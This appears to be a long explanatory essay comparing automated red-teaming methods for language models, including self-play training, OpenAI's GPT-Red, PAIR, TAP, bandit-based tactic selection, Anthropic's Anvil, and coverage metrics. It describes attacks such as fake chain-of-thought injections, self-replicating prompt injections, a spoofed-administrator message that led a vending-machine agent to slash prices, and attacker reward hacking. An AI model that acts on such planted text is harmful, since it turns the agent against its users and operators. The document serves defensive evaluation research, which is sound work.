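Their experiments give more direct support. In an ablation, a repeat of an experiment with one component removed, they trained only the attacker and kept the defender fixed. The attacker used a single tactic, out of a list of 35, in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning. The attacker that trained alone also tended to drift from the request it was supposed to rewrite.

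The defenders also improved, but they were still far from secure. On a published set of disguised harmful requests, attacks on Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, succeeded 74.2% of the time before training. That rate fell to 50.5% when Liu and colleagues trained the defender on fixed attacks, and to 37.2% with self-play. They also report reductions of up to 95%, but that figure comes from undisguised requests to another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the rate was already low and fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

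### How GPT-Red works

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies self-play on a much larger scale. Its targets are mostly agents that browse the web, read email, call software tools or write code. It is mainly meant to find prompt injections, although it was also trained to find jailbreaks.

Wallace and colleagues tried to confine the attacker, GPT-Red, to what a real outsider might control. GPT-Red can replace one search result when the target is searching the web, or alter a few minor files, such as a downloaded market report, when the target is preparing slides. It can't change the user's instruction files or how the target's tools work. GPT-Red's goals include stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory.

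In other respects, the threat model favors the attacker, which has much more information than someone planting text on a public web page normally would. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will replace. It can also query the target a limited number of times before committing to an attack. After a query, it sometimes sees everything the target did, and often the probabilities the target assigned to its words.

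GPT-Red makes these queries through a tool, by writing a draft attack into a file and submitting the file. The system inserts the draft at the agreed place in the target's task, lets the target continue, and returns the result with comments from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the draft, or write a short program that generates and tests many variations. The reward depends on the final attack, not on these practice queries.

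A mixture of ordinary programs and language models first checks that the attack follows the rules, and an invalid attack receives zero reward. The rules may require it to fit the format of a tool's output, for example, or stay under a certain length. In the jailbreak exercises, Wallace and colleagues also reject an attack that already contains the forbidden information and only asks the target to translate it, since the target's answer would give the attacker no new information. Without such checks, training would favour reward hacking.

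The attacker and the defender usually have separate rewards. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender has to resist the attack and also finish the user's original task, so it can't succeed by ignoring every email. Both sides can lose, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum. For example, an injection may fail to steal any data but still distract the agent from booking the user's meeting.

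Wallace and colleagues built most of the exercises from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models in ordinary skills. GPT-Red therefore trained in a wide range of realistic settings, and the supply of exercises can grow as OpenAI trains its models to do new kinds of work.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against GPT-5.5 and a range of earlier models. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of one of OpenAI's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

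### What changed during training

In smaller self-play experiments, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. The attacker started with simple attacks, such as a bare command to ignore earlier instructions, and later developed more elaborate ones. Later versions of the attacker also did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker wasn't just forgetting old strategies as it learned new ones.

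The best-known of the later attacks is the fake chain of thought. Many models write working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The attacker plants text that imitates those notes, and the target may then act on the planted conclusion as if it were its own.

OpenAI's researchers had not seen this attack before. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that another team found a very similar one at around the same time, during a hackathon where OpenAI had invited people to look for flaws in one of its open models. OpenAI says that GPT-Red found it first. Either way, the episode is good evidence that a trained attacker can come up with ideas at the level of current research, but weaker evidence that it can find attacks people would miss, since people found a similar one.

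Wallace and colleagues also tried simpler forms of training. With a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Adding more defenders, each resistant to different attacks, made it useful for the attacker to learn about the one it faced. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one model did not always work on the other eight, which suggests the attacker had tailored them.

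Wallace and colleagues also trained the attacker without updating the defender. It became good at beating that defender but did worse against models it hadn't trained against, and it was more likely to repeat itself. They give no figures for this experiment or for the runs with a single defender. Liu and colleagues' result of 86.3% is consistent with these findings, though it comes from much smaller models.

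### How much of the success comes from training

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people wrote indirect prompt injections against AI agents. They then had GPT-Red, which had not trained on any of these scenarios, attack GPT-5.1. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

Part of GPT-Red's 71-percentage-point lead over people comes from being able to test drafts against the target, and only the remainder comes from reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, the model that GPT-Red started from, without any attack training. It roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack for each scenario and couldn't query the target, and it did much better when it could. GPT-Red did better still, even when both models made the same number of queries.

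The choice of target also matters, because a model newer than GPT-5.1 would have been harder for every attacker. GPT-5.1 had been through a good deal of robustness training, but it came out before OpenAI began training its production models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

Another test better isolates the effect of training. GPT-Red and the untrained GPT-5.5 both tried to steal data from a coding agent, using the same tools and applying what they had learned in earlier attempts. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. The experiment was small, with ten scenarios and three runs for each attacker, but it suggests that training matters most when the obvious attacks have failed.

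GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack used false details to make the message seem to come from a trusted administrator. A bank has to worry about this kind of failure too, although few outside attackers would have such a close copy of its chatbot to practise on.

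### What the target learned

OpenAI isn't releasing GPT-Red, so the bank's team can't run it against their chatbot. They could still benefit by building the chatbot on a model trained against it. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, and Wallace and colleagues say this was the main purpose of the project.

The company reports that GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 in the rebuilt competition is below 4%. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the model, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The company also says that the model's ordinary abilities didn't suffer and that it didn't start refusing legitimate requests.

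The 84% and 4% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded and the second is an average over individual attempts. As with ASR@k, an attacker that can keep trying will succeed in many more scenarios than the average per attempt suggests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) puts the average for indirect attacks on Sol at 3.77%, and notes that this isn't the probability of a breach in a real product.

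The results also depend on which attacks the testers count. According to MIT Technology Review, some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5 and less than 23% of the time on GPT-5.6. That is a large improvement, but GPT-5.6 still fails against these attacks much more often than it does on average.

Wallace and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.6 had only memorised the attacks it trained on. They used the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks for training and kept the stronger half for testing. They also kept whole datasets and one type of work, agentic coding, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. It also resisted all the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition, although a grading error made one appear to succeed. Its resistance therefore generalised beyond the attacks it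 trained on, but many of the hardest attacks still worked.

OpenAI continued this training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resists 99.79% of the company's own indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

The gain was smaller against Gray Swan's attacks. In a test with 1,810 attacks from its competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell by a factor of about three, from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

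These measures differ, but they can be roughly compared. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts requires an average of at least 0.6% per attempt, because $0.994^{15}\approx0.915$. That is nearly three times the 0.21% from OpenAI's own tests. Gray Swan had selected its attacks, which may explain part of the difference. We would also expect such a difference if a model learns to resist the attacker it was trained against better than it resists attackers in general.

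### What the trained attacker misses

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red's win over humans in one competition doesn't make it better than people at red teaming in general. People may find new scenarios, or whole classes of attack, that GPT-Red misses. It was also trained less on images, jailbreaks and attacks that take several turns of conversation. MIT Technology Review reports that it isn't good at this kind of back-and-forth, which a human attacker would have little trouble with.

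This is a significant gap for the bank. GPT-Red's results are most relevant to a chatbot that reads transaction descriptions or emails from strangers, and much less informative about whether a customer could talk the chatbot into something it shouldn't do over twenty messages.

Most of the tests also left out system-level safeguards, such as filters and monitoring. Wallace and colleagues note that this makes attacks look more successful than they would be against the finished product. The missing classes of attack make the product look safer than it is, since a low score doesn't count failures that GPT-Red didn't look for. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and it probably varies by product.

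A trained attacker also depends on people for its goals. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes an attack that OpenAI discovered in June 2026 and disclosed in September. The hostile text gets an agent to carry out a task and copy the text into its outgoing message or file, where another agent might read it. OpenAI saw this only in simulation, and its examples show one agent copying the text rather than the text spreading through several agents.

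People and other models contributed to the discovery that the headline credits to GPT-Red. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same disclosure, the researchers had added copying to the attacker's list of objectives, and the attacker worked out how to do it. The report also says that GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool, found the most elaborate example, in which a series of Slack messages gradually led an agent away from its task. A system modelled on GPT-Red found the simpler examples involving email and files.

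OpenAI has since made self-copying one of GPT-Red's regular training goals. The company can also use human discoveries more directly. When a person finds an attack that GPT-Red has missed, OpenAI can give GPT-Red that attack and ask for all the variations.

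## The middle view: adaptive search over hand-written parts

Supporters of a middle view think that adapting to the target matters most, and that it requires neither a trained attacker nor a fixed script. Any capable language model can vary a known attack without special training. It can rewrite the prompt, read the target's refusal and try again, starting from the thousands of attacks already published.

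### How a prompted attacker searches

PAP, PAIR and TAP all use an ordinary language model as the attacker. They differ in how much feedback it gets.

In PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts), the attacker rewrites a plain request once, using a persuasion technique, such as an appeal to authority, from a list that people compiled. The attacker never sees the target's answer, so the tester can only try several techniques and keep whatever works.

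PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) adds a loop in which the attacker writes a prompt, the target answers and a judge scores the answer. The attacker then uses the answer and the score to revise the prompt. The attacker's weights never change, so what it learns stays in the text of that exchange, and it starts over with each new goal.

A single line of refinement can get stuck on an idea that almost works. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) pursues several at once. Suppose it holds three prompts and writes three revisions of each. It discards any of the nine that no longer fit the goal, sends the rest to the target, keeps the three with the best scores and revises those three in the same way.

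More feedback seems to help, though not always by much. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces scores on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Against Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, PAP succeeded on 16% of requests, PAIR on 22% and TAP on 24%. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also reports the number of calls to language models. Against the slightly newer Llama-3.1-70B, PAIR and TAP both succeeded on 60% of requests, but TAP made 762 calls per request and PAIR made 26. Against GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 66% of requests and PAIR on 53%.

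All these attackers have to work out most of the details by trial and error. Zymet and colleagues argue that this tends to produce a narrow range of attacks and wastes the ones people have already documented.

### Choosing combinations with a bandit

WildTeaming, a 2024 system, makes more use of those attacks. It draws a harmful request and one or more jailbreak tactics from a large collection, then instructs an attacker model to write an attack from them. A tactic is a short description of an approach, such as presenting the request as part of a story. Zymet and colleagues at the bank Capital One describe the collection as crowdsourced from the internet. They used 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics from it, which gives about 670 million possible pairs.

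WildTeaming chooses its combinations at random, so its earlier successes don't affect later choices. Adaptive Instruction Composition keeps the same collection and the same attacker instructions but uses a *contextual bandit* to choose the combinations. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of them has to divide the money between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better. "Contextual" means that the algorithm also has some information about each machine before playing it.

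Each trial goes as follows.

1. The system draws 500 pairs at random, each with one request and one tactic.
2. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, converts each pair into a list of 20.
3. A small neural network uses those numbers to predict how likely each pair is to succeed, and the system works out how uncertain each prediction is.
4. The system draws a random score for each pair from a bell curve centred on the prediction, with a width set by the uncertainty. It picks the pair with the highest score.
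5. The attacker writes an attack from that pair, the target answers, and a judge returns 1 or 0.
6. The network adjusts its weights to fit the result. If the attack succeeded, the system never uses that exact pair again.

The random draw in the fourth step, known as Thompson sampling, balances exploration against exploitation. Suppose the network predicts a 40% chance of success for pair A, with a standard deviation of 5 points because the system has tried many similar pairs. For pair B it predicts 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. B gets the higher score about 31% of the time. If further trials confirm the 30% and narrow B's standard deviation to 5 points, that falls to about 8%. The system keeps testing unfamiliar pairs, but tests them less often once it has good evidence that they are worse.

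In symbols, the score for pair $k$ is a draw from $\mathcal{N}(\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$, where $\mu_k$ is the network's prediction and

$$\sigma_k^2=\lambda\,g_k^{\top}U^{-1}g_k.$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the network's weights. The matrix $U$ starts as $\lambda$ times the identity matrix, and after each trial the system adds $gg^{\top}$ to it for the pair it chose. A pair that resembles earlier choices therefore gets a small variance.

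The tester controls exploration through $\lambda$. In a toy version with one weight and every gradient equal to 1, the variance after $n$ trials is $\lambda/(\lambda+n)$. After 20 trials, it is 0.5 if $\lambda$ is 20 and 0.2 if $\lambda$ is 5. A smaller $\lambda$ shrinks the variance faster, so the system exploits more and explores less.

Zymet and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, and it is a simple form in which every decision gets an immediate reward. Training updates only a component with 2,201 weights and leaves the attacker model, Mixtral-8x7B, which has tens of billions of weights, unchanged.

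### What the bandit found in 10,000 trials

Zymet and colleagues ran random combination and two versions of the bandit for 10,000 trials each against three open models. The "subtle" version explores more and the "aggressive" one exploits more. The table gives the number of successful attacks, with the number of distinct requests among them in brackets.

| Target | Random combination | Subtle bandit | Aggressive bandit |
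|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

Against Llama-3-70B, the aggressive bandit had about five times as many successes as random combination but covered only 22% more distinct requests. It mostly got the same requests through with different tactics, which the system allows because it blocks only exact repeats of a request and tactic together. The subtle bandit had about a third as many successes as the aggressive one but covered more distinct requests. A team that wants to know which topics its chatbot handles badly would do better with the subtle version.

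The aggressive bandit also showed mild diversity collapse. Its successful requests became more alike over time, and against Llama-3-70B they were concentrated in medicine and health, although its tactics stayed varied. Zymet and colleagues take this as a sign that the targets' training defends against particular topics more than particular tactics.

What the bandit learned partly carried over to other targets. A bandit trained against Mistral-7B succeeded in 25% of its attacks on Llama-3-70B without further training, compared with 9% for random combination and 45% for a bandit trained on Llama-3-70B itself. A bandit trained on Llama-3-70B did almost as well against Mistral-7B as one trained on Mistral-7B.

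The judge in these runs was Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that Zymet and colleagues acknowledge may flag safe answers and miss harmful ones. Like an RL-trained attacker, the bandit is rewarded for finding answers that the judge wrongly flags. One of the successes they print is an answer agreeing that exercise can replace therapy, which is bad advice but much less serious than help with a weapon.

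On HarmBench, the aggressive bandit succeeded on all 400 requests against Mistral-7B and on 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. The best competing method, AutoDAN-Turbo, in which a model invents tactics and stores the ones that work, scored 97.6% and 67.2%. But the bandit had first trained for 10,000 trials against each target, and it got up to 150 attempts at each request. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 1.8% chance would be enough to reach 93.4%.

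The 150-attempt limit follows AutoDAN-Turbo's procedure, so that comparison is fairer than the ones with PAIR and TAP. But Zymet and colleagues took all the rival scores from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper, and they don't report how random combination would do with 150 attempts. It might do very well, since random pairs succeeded in 9% of trials against Llama-3-70B. The 10,000-trial comparison is better evidence that the bandit's choices help.

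### Adding to the toolbox

A bandit can only choose attacks that are already in its collection. AutoRedTeamer is designed to keep expanding the collection. One agent searches recent research papers for jailbreaks and scores them for novelty and reported performance. It writes code for the promising attacks and for some combinations of its own, then tests each one on a small set of requests. If an attack succeeds less than 30% of the time, the agent revises it. A second agent chooses attacks from the collection, using a memory of which attacks and sequences of attacks have worked on similar requests.

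Zhou and colleagues gave the system four attacks from earlier human work, and it added eight. With all twelve, it succeeded on 82% of 240 HarmBench requests against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 75% using only the original four and 78% using only the additions. The gain from combining them was modest, and the additions came largely from papers written by people.

AutoRedTeamer made 14 model calls per request, after 82 calls to build the toolbox. The 46% reduction it claims matches a comparison with PAIR, which made 26 calls per request. AutoDAN-Turbo made only 8 calls per request, but it needed about 60,000 calls of preparation. It would have to attack roughly 10,000 requests before its total fell below AutoRedTeamer's. AutoDAN-Turbo also attacked GPT-4o more successfully, at 76% to AutoRedTeamer's 69%.

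AutoRedTeamer's result against Claude 3.5 Sonnet also drew on human work. It succeeded on 28% of requests, compared with 5% or less for the other adaptive methods. Its initial toolbox included one expert's jailbreak prompt, which succeeded on 14% of requests when used alone as a static attack.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that has a much larger set of tools, with more than 45 attack methods, 450 transformations and 130 automatic judges. The tester states a goal in plain language. The agent picks methods, writes a script that combines them, runs it and sorts the results by severity. The tester can then ask it to try a different method on the same target, without writing any code.

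Dheekonda and colleagues tried it on Llama 4 Scout, a mid-size open model from Meta. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks on 68 goals, using 7,727 trials. They report an attack success rate of 85%, based on 573 "findings". But the same results list only 401 full jailbreaks and 20 partial ones, with 253 refusals, so at least 152 of the findings must be refusals. Counting only full jailbreaks, the rate is 59.5%.

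The three hours are probably the more useful result. The run used only three of the attack methods, one of them TAP, and four of the transformations. Attacks with no transformation had a reported success rate of 80%, and a target this easy can't show whether the agent chooses well from its large library. Dheekonda and colleagues say they haven't compared its choices with an expert's.

### Claude as the attacker

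Anthropic's Anvil relies much less on a library. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西, describes many copies of Claude running in parallel and independently attacking a protected model and its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Researchers can suggest strategies to start with, such as spreading a request over several messages. Each copy reads the responses and decides what to send next. Anvil also has tools for examining the classifiers' scores, which an outside attacker normally couldn't see.

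In October 2026 Anthropic compared its automated system with people who had competed for bounties to get past its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) points out that the comparison covers one set of challenges and doesn't show that AI is better than safety experts in general.

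Anvil was the stronger attacker, but people still covered more kinds of attack. 智东西 reports that Anthropic took samples of both sides' attacks and had Claude sort them into 54 strategies. People and Anvil shared 30 of these, 18 came only from people, and 6 came only from Anvil. Anvil had a higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, and its own six had a median score of 0.65, against 0.38 for those that only people used. If a developer had fixed only what Anvil found, some of the 18 human strategies might still have worked.

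Anthropic also tested whether Anvil could get a protected model to carry out hacking tasks in a simulated environment. Anvil completed 118 of 124 tasks, compared with 75 for Anthropic's previous automated system on a similar budget. The older system could also take back a message and try another, but it lacked tools for examining classifier scores and exploring complex strategies. Some of the gain therefore comes from better information and tools rather than adaptation itself.

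A third set of tests covered attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning. For these, Anthropic turned some of Anvil's discoveries into a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that worked before. The library cuts an evaluation from about a day to three hours and ranks the defences in the same order. Anthropic measures how many requests Anvil needs before half the sessions succeed. For Opus 5.5, successive classifier updates raised that number from 2,631 to 9,003. Even when the success rate has reached 100%, this measure shows whether a defence has made attacks harder.

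Fixed attacks made the defences look more effective. When Anthropic replayed old attacks, the share that the classifiers missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. In real traffic to Opus 5, the success rate of extraction attempts fell only from 18.6% to 8.1%. Other defences changed over the same period, and the two figures don't cover the same mix of models and attempts. Still, a team that looked only at the replay would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

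### What the search inherits

The library limits which attacks Adaptive Instruction Composition can search for. If none of its 13,311 tactics describes planting text that looks like the target's own notes, as GPT-Red's fake chain of thought does, the bandit can't select that tactic. The attacker model might improvise something similar while writing an attack, but the bandit would credit the success to whichever request and tactic it had picked. AutoRedTeamer could add the attack once somebody published it. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can find such an attack before it is published, because its reward doesn't depend on whether the tactic is on a list.

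Zymet and colleagues accept that systems like AutoDAN-Turbo can learn tactics that nobody has recorded. They reply that a safety team is also responsible for known attacks, which an attacker that invents its own is not guaranteed to try. This seems right to me for a bank, which would find it hard to explain why a published jailbreak worked on its customer chatbot.

The collection also determines what kind of failure the search looks for. Zymet and colleagues use only requests for harmful content and leave indirect prompt injection to future work. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, instead search for categories of ordinary user queries that lead a model to break its developer's specification for its character. Such a search could find failures that customers trigger without meaning any harm, which a collection of jailbreak tactics would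 probably miss.

Six of Anvil's strategy types didn't appear in the human sample, which is evidence against the claim that only a trained attacker can find something new. Training may still matter on the hardest targets, where the untrained GPT-5.5 stopped making progress but GPT-Red didn't. Anthropic and OpenAI used different targets and goals, so we can't tell from their results which attacker is better.

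Adaptive search, like reinforcement learning, needs some early success to learn from. If random pairs worked once in 10,000 tries, a bandit would have a 37% chance of finishing 10,000 trials without a success. The three models that Zymet and colleagues attacked were much easier to break than such a target. Practising on an easier target first may help, as the transfer from Mistral-7B to Llama-3-70B suggests, but they haven't tried this on a target that random pairs would almost never break.

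A prompted attacker is also limited by the model it runs on. 智东西 reports that Anvil generally succeeded more often with a stronger Claude model. But when Anthropic left the attacking model's own safeguards on, they blocked 97% of the sessions, 85% of them at the first request. The bank's team would face the same obstacle if it used a leading commercial model as its attacker, and might have to use a weaker open model instead.

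## Coverage: which failures each method finds

Suppose the bank's team runs a probe library and a trained attacker against its chatbot, and each produces 500 successful attacks. The two methods may still differ in how many faults they found. One method's 500 attacks might all exploit the same fault, much as the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained kept generating questions about being invisible.

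"Coverage" can mean at least three things. Goal coverage is the range of failures a test is meant to provoke, such as revealing a customer's balance or inventing a software package. Tactic coverage is the range of methods it uses to provoke them, such as role play or instructions hidden in a document. Weak-point coverage is the share of the target's faults that the test finds. One fault can allow many successful attacks. If the chatbot accepts as genuine any text that looks like a notice from the bank, hundreds of differently worded notices will work, and one fix would stop them all.

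A test can do well on one kind of coverage and badly on the others. A library may include many goals but only a few tactics for each. An attacker trained against a toxicity classifier searches only for toxic text, even if it learns many tactics.

### How testers measure coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is a count of categories. With garak's tags, for example, a team can see which categories a scan touched. But a category with one weak prompt counts as much as a category with fifty good ones, and the count can't include a failure that nobody has put on the list. Counting tactics is harder because an attacker model doesn't usually label its attacks. Testers may have a program match each attack to the nearest of a few short descriptions, but an attack that combines two tactics still gets only one label.

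Researchers who train attackers more often measure how similar the attacks are. An embedding model turns each attack $x_i$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x_i)$, and the average distance between all pairs of $n$ attacks is

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j))\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so an attacker that keeps writing near-copies gets a $D$ close to 0.

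This average can mislead because an attacker with fewer distinct attacks can score higher. Suppose one attacker alternates between two attacks that are 0.8 apart. About half of all pairs are identical and the rest are 0.8 apart, so $D$ is about 0.4. Another attacker writes 100 different attacks, each 0.3 away from every other. Its $D$ is 0.3, although it has tried fifty times as many different attacks. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* makes the same point, that a small set of dissimilar attacks can look diverse and still miss most of the prompts that would work.

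Embeddings also mix an attack's subject with its tactic. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that one of their attackers could ask for the same kind of satirical article about quite different harms. A defence against the satirical format might stop all of these attacks.

Testers can also group the successful attacks into clusters and count the clusters. This comes closer to counting weak points, since it ignores failed attacks and near-copies. But the count depends on how similar two attacks must be to share a cluster. It also grows with the number of attempts, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same number of attempts. A cluster also doesn't always correspond to a single fault. The surest way to check whether two clusters share a fault is to fix the fault behind one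 and see whether the attacks in the other still work.

Nobody knows how many tactics or faults exist, so the team can't convert any of these counts into a share of the total. It can roughly estimate the total from the overlap between two separate searches, as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in the next. In Anthropic's comparison of people with its automated attacker Anvil, the human sample contained 48 strategies and Anvil's contained 36, with 30 in both. If the samples were independent, the total would be about $48\times36/30\approx58$, four more than the 54 found. But easy strategies are likely to appear in both samples, so the true total is probably higher.

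### An attacker trained on garak's goals

Most trained attackers get their reward from a classifier that recognises toxic or otherwise unsafe text, so they aren't rewarded for finding invented packages or terminal control codes. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, which backs garak, tried to give a trained attacker the goals of a probe library.

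They took their goals from garak as plain-language descriptions and used fifteen for training. Most of these concern offensive language, such as insults, slurs and threats, but the list also includes product keys for Windows 10. They held back six others: terminal control codes, malware, code that takes over a server through a template tool called Jinja, and invented packages in Python, Ruby and Rust. They chose these six because the usual safety datasets contain few or no such failures.

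For each goal, a large language model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise a request, and five yes-or-no questions for a judge model. The attacker, a much smaller model (Qwen3-8B), received one example and one disguise at a time and wrote an attack. The target answered, the judge applied the five questions, and GRPO updated the attacker. The large model needs only a description of the goal, so it can also write instructions for goals the attacker has never seen.

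| Goals | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker | Judge in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 training goals | 33.89% | 85% | Language model with the written questions |
| 6 unseen goals | 20.87% | 29.35% | garak's detectors |

Training helped by about 8 percentage points on the unseen goals, compared with 51 on the training goals. The unfamiliar goals may not explain all of that difference, because the judge also changed and garak's detectors make errors. On some unseen goals, both attackers scored zero because the large model's instructions no longer matched what the detector looks for. For example, in one attempt to leak data through an image link, the instructions didn't make clear that the target had to produce an image.

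The choice of attacker also affects coverage of unseen goals. Padmakumar and colleagues chose the attacker in the table for its results on the training goals. Another attacker, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the unseen goals. Success on some unseen goals also peaked earlier in training than success on the training goals, which suggests that the attacker was starting to specialise. A team that wants wide goal coverage may do better to stop training early.

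Their first experiments show how much the judge affects what an attacker looks for. They trained an attacker on one goal at a time, using garak's detector to supply the reward. The malware detector only checks whether an answer contains code, so the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes. This often earned the reward, whether or not the script could do harm. With many goals and the written questions, they found no significant reward hacking.

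Training didn't make the attacks more varied. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers, measured by average pairwise similarity. Much of the variety seems to have come from the examples and disguises in the instructions. Padmakumar and colleagues also tried adding a reward for diversity. In one configuration, the attacks became more varied than the untrained model's, and the attacker did better on unseen goals but slightly worse on the training goals. In the configuration that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed. They had the resources for only one run of each, so it is hard to say which outcome is typical.

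These results don't show whether a trained attacker finds more failures than garak. Padmakumar and colleagues deliberately left out garak's own prompts, so the 20.87% is an untrained model's score, not the library's. A direct comparison would require sending garak's prompts and the trained attacker's prompts to the same targets, with the same detectors and the same number of attempts, and counting the failures that only one set of prompts triggered.

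### How training narrows an attacker

Diversity collapse still affects recent attackers. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) used GRPO to train attackers, both alone and in alternation with a defender. Their best attacker against GPT-4.1, which could send several messages, succeeded on 90% and 91% of the requests in two public sets. But training tended to leave the attackers with a narrow set of framings. In one sample, the attacker almost always presented its request as research for a thriller or a crime novel.

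Training against a narrow attacker may also leave the defender vulnerable to other kinds of attack. After training, the defender's failure rate fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on one public set of harmful prompts, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a set of jailbreaks that people had used in the wild. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the defender had seen too few kinds of attack.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the narrowing with a different defender and tracked it through training. A 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender trained together for 12 rounds. Each round had two attacker updates, then one defender update. For each attacker update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. Each successful attack earned a reward of 1 and each failed attack earned 0, with no reward for variety.

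Tava measured variety on 26 other requests, with eight attacks on each. If $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between the attacks on request $b$ after $u$ updates, attack diversity retention is

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

An ADR of 1 means the attacker is as varied as it was before training, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter of its variety. Before training, Tava decided to count a run as narrowed if the whole 95% interval around its ADR fell below 0.75 while the attacks kept working.

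All three runs met that standard at round 12, with values of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender rose from 4% to 85% in the first run, from 0% to 58% in the second and from 0% to 77% in the third. In two of the runs, ADR rose well above 1 before the narrowing appeared, so a tester who checked after a few updates might have concluded that training was increasing variety.

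Some of the loss may be due to how it was measured. The attacks grew longer during training, and the embedding model gave longer attacks higher similarity scores even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the values at round 12 were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also ended the experiment, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that all three runs had crossed the threshold, so the intervals suggest more certainty than is justified.

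The average also hides a difference in tactics. Two of the runs had an ADR of 0.63 at round 12. In the first, 79% of the final successes framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical. In the second, these framings made up 32%, and three other families of attack made up most of the rest. A defence against fictional and hypothetical framing would have stopped most of the first attacker's successes but only about a third of the second's.

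### Where the narrowing starts

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) looked for the cause by training three versions of the attacker from the same starting point. The table gives the ADR of each.

| Version | After 12 attacker updates | After 24 attacker updates |
|---|---|---|
| Defender trains too | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Defender stays fixed | 0.496 | 0.519 |
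| Defender trains too, attacker takes half-size steps | 0.995 | 0.705 |

In Tava's experiment, a defender that kept learning delayed the attacker's narrowing by about six updates, but its advantage over a fixed defender had disappeared by the end. This complicates the case for self-play. Liu and colleagues found that self-play gave much more variety than a fixed defender, and GPT-Red's many defenders seemed to help too. However, Tava's defender received only small updates, and one that learned faster might have done more.

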